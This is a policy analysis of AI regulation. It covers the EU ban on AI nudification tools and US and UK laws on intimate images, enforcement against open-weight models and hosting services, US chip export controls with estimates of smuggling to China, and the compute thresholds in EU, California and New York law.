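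National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) says that for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A nudification business with €1 million in annual turnover would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000.

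**The United States** regulates the publication of these images. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, people who post intimate images without consent, real or AI-made, can face criminal penalties. Platforms must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the platform rules on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints.

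The agency also used the Act against tool suppliers. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen of them. But the FTC's complaint was that people had no way to request the removal of images, and it did not formally find that the sites had violated the Act. Under this Act, a site could add a removal form and go on making images for its customers.

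**Britain** has separate offenses for users and suppliers. Parliament passed the offense of creating such images in 2025, but the government did not bring it into force until the Grok scandal, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) recounts. Prosecutors have up to three years after the act to bring a case. The offense does not extend to Scotland or Northern Ireland, according to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity.

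The later offense, in section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, is aimed at the businesses behind the tools. The section, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making, adapting, supplying or offering such a tool, but does not mention possession. In October the Home Office issued guidance for police on the new offenses, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

British law is stricter about children. Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images* explains that making or possessing a realistic sexual image of a child is a crime even if a computer generated it. In the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act, the government also included a ban on possessing tools designed to make such images. The ban covers someone who has the software at home and has shared nothing, although police still need a reason to look.

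### Open weights cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes an image generator's weights, it can no longer refuse requests or fix a safeguard that fails. Users can remove the safeguards, and a safer new version does not replace the copies they already have. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of an early version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but other people kept offering the same model.

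The EU regulation partly allows for this problem. Developers' corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, and what is reasonable depends partly on whether the release was open-source. A developer that publishes a model with good safeguards has probably not broken the ban if somebody makes major technical changes to remove them, but anyone who then offers the altered model for making forbidden images has broken it. *Targeted and Ignored*, an October 2026 policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues from the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation, argues that the rules should also cover the misuse of open-weight models. Even with that change, authorities would need to find the person misusing the model.

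A model on a home computer sends no records to its developer, so police usually learn of private use when the user contacts somebody else. In 2024 a British court jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for crimes that included making AI images of child abuse. He had offered to make some for an undercover officer. The same year, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, alleging that he had made abuse images with an open-weight generator and sent some to a boy on Instagram. Instagram had reported his account.

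In February 2025 the federal judge in the Wisconsin case dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the Supreme Court held in 1969 that the Constitution lets Americans keep obscene material in their own homes. Possession would not have been protected if the images had shown a real child. The charges of producing and distributing them went ahead, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. Under the judge's ruling, a law against private possession of such images could fail in an American court even if police had perfect evidence.

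### Release, distillation and theft

Publishing a model's weights is the most obvious way for a capability to spread beyond the company that developed it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general capability. This gap matters little for sexual images, because freely available models can already make convincing ones, but it matters more for a dangerous ability that only the newest models have. If the lag holds, rules that cover only closed models would restrict such an ability for about four months before the public could download a comparable model.

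Distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, can help competitors catch up without getting the original weights. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many accounts might have looked like ordinary heavy users. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in these accusations, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much ability the other models gained.

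A company can also lose control of its model's weights. In October 2022 intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small American company, and its image model soon appeared online. Meta restricted its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. An American plan to control exports of advanced model weights covered only unpublished weights.

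A law can require developers to guard unpublished weights against theft, but distillation is harder to prevent because customers can use a model's outputs to train another model.

### Hosts, app stores and search engines

Most people who use a nudification service depend on other companies to find it, reach it or pay for it. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudification sites, which together had averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous six months. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. A regulator that can't identify a site's owner may still be able to identify these suppliers.

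App stores are another place to intervene. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 102 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress people in photographs. Together they had about 705 million downloads, but many were general image-editing or face-swapping apps, so the total does not show how many people made sexual images. The two companies removed dozens of the apps after the group and reporters contacted them.

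On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, The Brussels Times reported. It made these requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The requests were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

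Search results for a site can remain after the site is gone. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women. For 26 members, Google's index still held records from domains that had disappeared, some because authorities had seized them. The researchers want search engines to delete all results for a seized domain automatically.

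The figure of 50 combines several kinds of results. The researchers found manipulated sexual images currently online for eight members, all women. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which placed links to nudification tools beside a member's biography or portrait. Some of the other results may have been leftovers or pages that used a politician's name to attract traffic. The categories overlap, and the researchers could not count images that people kept at home or exchanged in private messages. The audit does show that anyone searching for a politician's name could easily find a tool to misuse her picture.

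Some court actions have reached the operators themselves. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites that had received more than 200 million visits in the first six months of that year. By June 2025, ten were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop operating such sites. Fewer services were available as a result, but the figures do not show how many visitors moved to a competitor. Indicator's later total does not show this either, because it covered different sites and counted visitors rather than visits.

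A private company can act faster than a court. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. The closure removed an established community and its archive, but not the copies that members had saved.

Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the EU ban will be difficult to enforce against platforms hosted outside Europe. Clearview AI's unpaid fines show how little a regulator can do to a company with no local assets. But Clearview could ignore Europe because its customers were elsewhere. A nudification site that wants European customers needs ways for them to find and pay it, and some of the companies that provide these have European assets.

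### Is the ban pointless if people can run the tools at home?

The Grok episode suggests that many people who lose an easy service won't switch to a private model, which weakens the argument that bans are pointless. People could already make sexual images with AI, and free generators they could run at home had existed since 2022. The main change was that making them became easy, free and popular when Grok let millions of X users request an image by typing a reply. The New York Times counted about 312,000 Grok images on X in the nine days before the surge and 4.4 million in the next nine. Not all were sexual, and publicity from Musk contributed to the increase. Output fell sharply after X restricted the feature to paying users.

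A survey of young Americans also suggests this. Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that 2 percent, or about 24 people, admitted making deepfake nudes of others. They said they found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. The group is too small for precise conclusions, and others may have lied. But regulators can reach all three channels, and a teenager acting on impulse is less likely to persist than an adult with a long-standing interest in abuse images.

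The critics are largely right about those determined adults. Removing an app does not stop someone who already has an open-weight model, and that person may produce far more images than a casual user. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that finds and removes abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These figures cover only the videos analysts found, but better search methods alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

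Other counts are much less useful for judging a ban. America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images while checking data for AI training. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how many new images people generated.

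Nobody can yet measure the effect of the EU ban because it began to apply only on December 2, 2026. A useful test would compare how app downloads and traffic to the same sites changed in Europe after that date with how they changed in countries without a ban. It would also have to follow replacement sites and account for Europeans who disguise their location. Even then, a fall in traffic would show that people used public services less, but not how many had begun using models at home.

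The ban can protect some victims without stopping every private user. When someone gives up after failing to find an app, the classmate they would have targeted is spared, even if someone else makes an image of another person. Companies also respond to the law. xAI could technically have restricted Grok everywhere, but it promised to block the editing only where it was illegal, so the protection it offered depended on whether a legislature had already acted.

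## AI chips: export controls and smuggling

Unlike an image generator, a chip cannot be downloaded, so chips should be among the easiest things to restrict if the argument for controlling AI through its hardware is right. The United States has been testing that argument since October 2022 with rules that limit the hardware Chinese companies can get, but not the models they may train. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules, says they aim to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

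Chinese companies also get American computing power legally, though smuggling gets most of the attention. They can buy some chips under license, and for years they could rent almost any chip located in another country.

### The limits and the chips built to fit them

BIS needed a number that would separate AI chips from chips for games and laptops. It takes a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. The result is the chip's total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying by length gives a chip about the same score whether it does fewer operations on long numbers or more on short ones. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

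TPP ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The 2022 rule required a license for chips that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, met both thresholds, with a score just under 5,000 and a data rate of exactly 600. Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so they needed no license. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model it released in December 2024.

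In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a license. It also added a measure of density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to keep buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. BIS controlled slower chips if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,368, just over 1 percent below the 2,400 limit, and a density of about 2.9.

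The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it has faster memory, which matters a great deal for inference and which TPP doesn't measure. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before BIS required a license for them in April 2025.

So regulators could define precisely what they restricted, as they could with 40-bit encryption keys. But a manufacturer can design a chip to fall just within a precise limit. Nvidia broke no rule by selling the H800 or the H20, and BIS took about a year to close the gap that allowed H800 sales.

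### Licensed sales and a worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS published a much broader rule. It required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere and set limits for individual countries, with easier terms for 18 close allies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that the rule created a control on the weights of advanced unpublished models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP.

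Two days before the May 15, 2025 compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had argued that limits on friendly countries would push them toward Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft's president told senators that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission welcomed the decision. One purpose of the rule was to reduce smuggling through third countries, but BIS never enforced it, so nobody can say whether it would have done so.

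The rules for China changed direction several times. In July 2025, three months after restricting the H20, the administration allowed its sale again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. China's internet regulator then told Chinese companies not to buy it. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* notes that federal prosecutors in Houston had announced that same morning that they had broken up an operation smuggling H100s and H200s.

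The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and more than six times the H20's score. In January 2026, officials began to consider applications to export it case by case instead of presuming that they would refuse, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists the conditions: an independent American laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen its own customers, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States.

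Under that cap, if Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Licensed trade on that scale would be comparable to the best estimates of all the smuggling up to the end of 2025.

Supporters of the sales argue that they give Nvidia revenue that would otherwise go to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Critics at the Atlantic Council answer that computing power was the one clear advantage the United States had left. Both arguments assume that the chips matter, which makes it hard to defend selling a chip while pursuing people who smuggle the same one, except as a way to collect revenue and control who buys it.

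### Renting chips abroad

From November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy an H100, just as its parent did. BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that this requirement was still in force, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the same subsidiary could rent time on another company's H100s nearby without a license. BIS had long advised that selling computing time was not exporting, because the seller sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

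Large companies seem to have used this freedom. MeriTalk reports that in a November 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press accounts of the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance training models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. If the accounts are accurate, much of that training was probably legal.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes part of this gap. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. For H100s, that is

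12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, citing TechCrunch. For Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips.

At the working rate assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about eight months to complete the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run from the introduction and more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit therefore allows useful work but not frontier training. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low because the abandoned worldwide rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a license.

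Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several connected buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites whose connections let them operate as a single pool. Counting other sites separately does little to help an operator with one large training run, whose chips must work together, but inference divides easily among unconnected machines.

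The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data center's owner needs permission to start renting restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt. The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. These shipments don't need a license if the recipient has an American parent company and the supplier files monthly reports.

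Enforcement will depend on what data center operators know and disclose about their customers. If an operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. This presumption gives Nvidia and the server makers a strong reason to ask operators about their customers, but it could be challenged in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed one, and that Congress never passed it.

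The same rule removed the control on model weights. This changed nothing in practice, because BIS had never enforced that control either. A Chinese company now faces a specific limit on renting chips to train a model, but no export rule written for model weights stops an American developer from sending it the weights of a trained model. The new rule restricts models at most indirectly. Holland & Knight quotes a passage that extends the license requirement to data centers whose customers, wherever they are, train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them.

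### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China in April 2026. Its median estimate was that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's, or roughly what the American company xAI owned at the time. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not capacity rented abroad.

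Smugglers have to divert a chip from the legal trade and then resell it to a buyer in China. Epoch therefore estimated the total smuggled twice, once from evidence about diversion and once from evidence about resale.

For diversion, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations that together alleged the loss of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

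total smuggled ≈ (alleged total × share that really arrived) ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The last term matters most. Epoch's median for it is about 25 percent, and its stated 90 percent range runs from 10 to 80 percent. (A footnote gives 10 to 60.) Its median for this method, about 530,000, implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. Holding that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives

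130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.3 million

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

130,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 160,000

This simplifies Epoch's model, which draws thousands of random values for every uncertain number, but it reproduces most of the model's range for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is close to a guess, because nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities catch about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they catch about a third. Epoch reasonably expects a higher rate than for drugs, because investigators who catch a regular smuggler can go back through old invoices.

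Two of the known cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, or 89 percent. Courts have yet to decide how many chips either case involved. Epoch cites a plea deal in only one of the cases it lists, which involved 1,776 H100s.

Epoch based its resale estimate on dealers in China, where selling these chips is not illegal and dealers advertise them. It multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, probably between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold in a year, somewhere between about 200 and 12,000. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch's final figure is an average of the resale and diversion estimates, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities.

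The two methods agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Several cases appear in both lists, and the same person, or at least the same team, chose the plausible ranges for both methods after seeing much the same press coverage.

There are two earlier estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The table gives medians from Epoch's comparison, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

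| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch's total is higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved newer and faster chips. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch based its resale method on the CNAS model, so the similarity of the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks. At the low end of the CNAS range for 2024, smuggling was only a minor problem, but the ChinaTalk and Epoch totals through the end of 2025 are too high for that even at the low ends of their ranges.

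Researchers who count only documented shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records for six months and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Some Chinese public institutions were therefore not hiding their purchases. In trade records for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It says these figures almost certainly understate the trade.

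### Super Micro: a guilty plea and a denial

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing restricted chips to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations.

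Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself, and that most went on to China. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly used false records to satisfy the manufacturer and showed fake equipment to inspectors, including some from the Commerce Department.

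Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang had not appeared in court. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says it is cooperating and that its current senior managers knew nothing of the scheme.

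The plea establishes that Sun took part in a conspiracy. It does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang, or settle whether the amount that reached China was closer to $500 million or $2.5 billion. Epoch's model allows for any amount from $1.25 billion up.

Officials think the buyer's electricity supply should have raised suspicion. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, says the servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-center space, which the buyer did not have, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation. The 100-megawatt figure is plausible, because Epoch counts about 80,000 chips in this case, which would need 102 megawatts at 10.2 kilowatts per eight chips. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America, not a warning sign.

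Nvidia has a point about startups, since many order hardware before they have anywhere to put it. But a buyer can't go without a data center indefinitely, and a hundred-megawatt power supply is hard to fake for long. Comparing a buyer's chip purchases with its power supply should therefore be a better test than visiting a warehouse. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

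### Megaspeed: an investigation without charges

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg reported that this included at least 136,000 chips, and that Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Epoch treats the difference of 50,000 as possibly smuggled. The gap does not prove where the chips went, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

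The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement it issued with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By November 2026 it had announced no charges.

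Commerce never put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. The conservative site RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that, according to the treasury secretary, four other agencies had wanted the company listed for months. It adds that the joint statement did not explain why Commerce had not listed it. It also quotes Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, who said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban.

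If McGuire is right, officials failed to act on a suspicion they had held since 2024. They had the legal power to cut the company off without waiting for a conviction. They may have had good reasons to wait, such as protecting a criminal investigation, but the departments have not given any.

### Who enforces the rules?

BIS had a total budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote its report in June 2025, and about $55 million of that went to enforcing export controls. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had made about $140 million in profit. The White House had asked Congress to raise the total budget to $313 million, which would still be only an eighth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. BIS also has to police exports of other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

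Prosecutors have become more active. According to the joint statement, 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. They include four people charged in Florida (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*) and three charged over an alleged plan to route chips through Thailand (Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Engadget reports a further arrest over chips worth $300 million. Singapore has arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. The joint statement says penalties across all export cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration, but it gives no amounts, so the increase is hard to interpret.

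Breaking the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, which is a much more serious threat to an American executive than to a dealer in Shenzhen. Cases are also slow. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and the indictment came almost two and a half years later. The servers had already gone to China by then, and American courts cannot order their return.

CNAS recommends rewards for whistleblowers, a requirement to notify BIS when chips change hands, and software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. The United States can set conditions on chips that its own companies sell, so none of these measures would need anything like the intrusive inspections that states have resisted under the biological weapons treaty.

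### Did the controls hold China back?

Epoch's figures imply that China had roughly 9 percent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. By those figures, smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up a third of China's capacity and 3 percent of the world's. Without them, China would have had about 6 percent. Across Epoch's full range of smuggling estimates, China's share runs from about 7 to 13 percent.

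That is low for the world's second-largest economy and the home of several leading AI companies. Before the October 2023 revision, Nvidia told investors that China and the other restricted markets normally provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. China's share would probably have fallen anyway as American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. But Chinese companies had the money to buy more chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

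Prices also suggest a shortage of chips in China. Epoch reports that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. People don't usually pay that much extra for something they don't need, which weakens Nvidia's argument that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need smuggled Nvidia chips. However, CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be unlikely in a severe shortage. The shortage may have become worse later, or it may always have been limited to large quantities of the newest chips.

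China's own production had not filled the gap by 2025. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time had about 80 percent of the H100's TPP, so this would equal at most 160,000 H100s, a third of what Epoch estimates was smuggled in that year. Kessler had an interest in a low figure, and some outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled parts that TSMC had made in Taiwan. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose training hardware was known, and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

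Opponents of the chip controls say, with some justification, that the controls created this competition by guaranteeing Huawei a market. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials in Washington shared this worry and that it was one reason for allowing the H200. The chip controls have increased demand for Huawei's products, but the Chinese government was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry before 2022. American controls on manufacturing equipment have also made it harder for that industry to grow and limited how many products Huawei can make.

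The critics' best evidence is the quality of Chinese models. The Atlantic Council's writers, who want strict controls, concede that China can build models that rival the leading American ones. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, and because most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, that gap is a fair guide to how far China is behind. The gap is small given that the controls had been running for four years.

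It is hard to know how much of that reflects a failure of the controls. Chinese developers trained on legal H800s, rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and, if Anthropic and OpenAI are right, copied abilities from American models through distillation. They also made real improvements in method, and many American improvements were public. A narrow gap in quality between the best American and Chinese models shows that Chinese companies found enough chips, or enough substitutes, to train a few very good models, but it doesn't show that chips were unimportant.

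A chip shortage should have more effect on how many such models a country can train and how many people can use them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 50,000 H100s about two months at the rate assumed earlier. That is less than 8 percent of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. Smuggling that is small relative to the world market could therefore supply one laboratory with enough chips for a frontier-scale run, while the rest of China's AI industry still had too few to serve its customers.

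## Compute thresholds in European and American law

American export rules limit which chips a Chinese company can get, but not what it trains on them. Compute thresholds apply to the training itself and trigger duties such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents to a regulator. No threshold now in law forbids training a model, however large, so these laws should be judged by whether they cover the right models and whether developers comply, not by how much training they have prevented.

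### The thresholds and their duties

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (a guideline) | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | As above |
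| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report before release and report safety incidents within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send risk assessments to the state | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

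The European Commission uses the 10²³ figure as a rule of thumb for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The figure comes from its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but describe how the Commission intends to enforce the law. An earlier draft proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models in its sample were academic research projects and not typical of the models the law was meant to cover.

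The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold, above which the Commission presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. A developer can contest this, but must obey the extra duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties. The American statutes allow no such adjustments and cover only models above 10²⁶.

California came close to a stricter law in 2024 with SB 1047, which, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security." A year later he signed SB 53, which has lighter duties and the same 10²⁶ threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges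 his objection in its opening findings, which accept that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. This version aligned key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

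### Which operations count?

Compute is easy to count for a single training run on existing text, but developers now train in stages. After the first large run, they fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Some of the training data is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it.

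The European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. That includes every stage that changes the weights. It also includes generating private synthetic data, even samples the developer threw away. Developers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

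These rules can decide whether a model passes the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model from the introduction has it write 25 trillion tokens of synthetic text, keeps the best 2.5 trillion and trains on those:

first run: 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

generating the text: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10¹²) = 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

training on the best tenth: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

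total: about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

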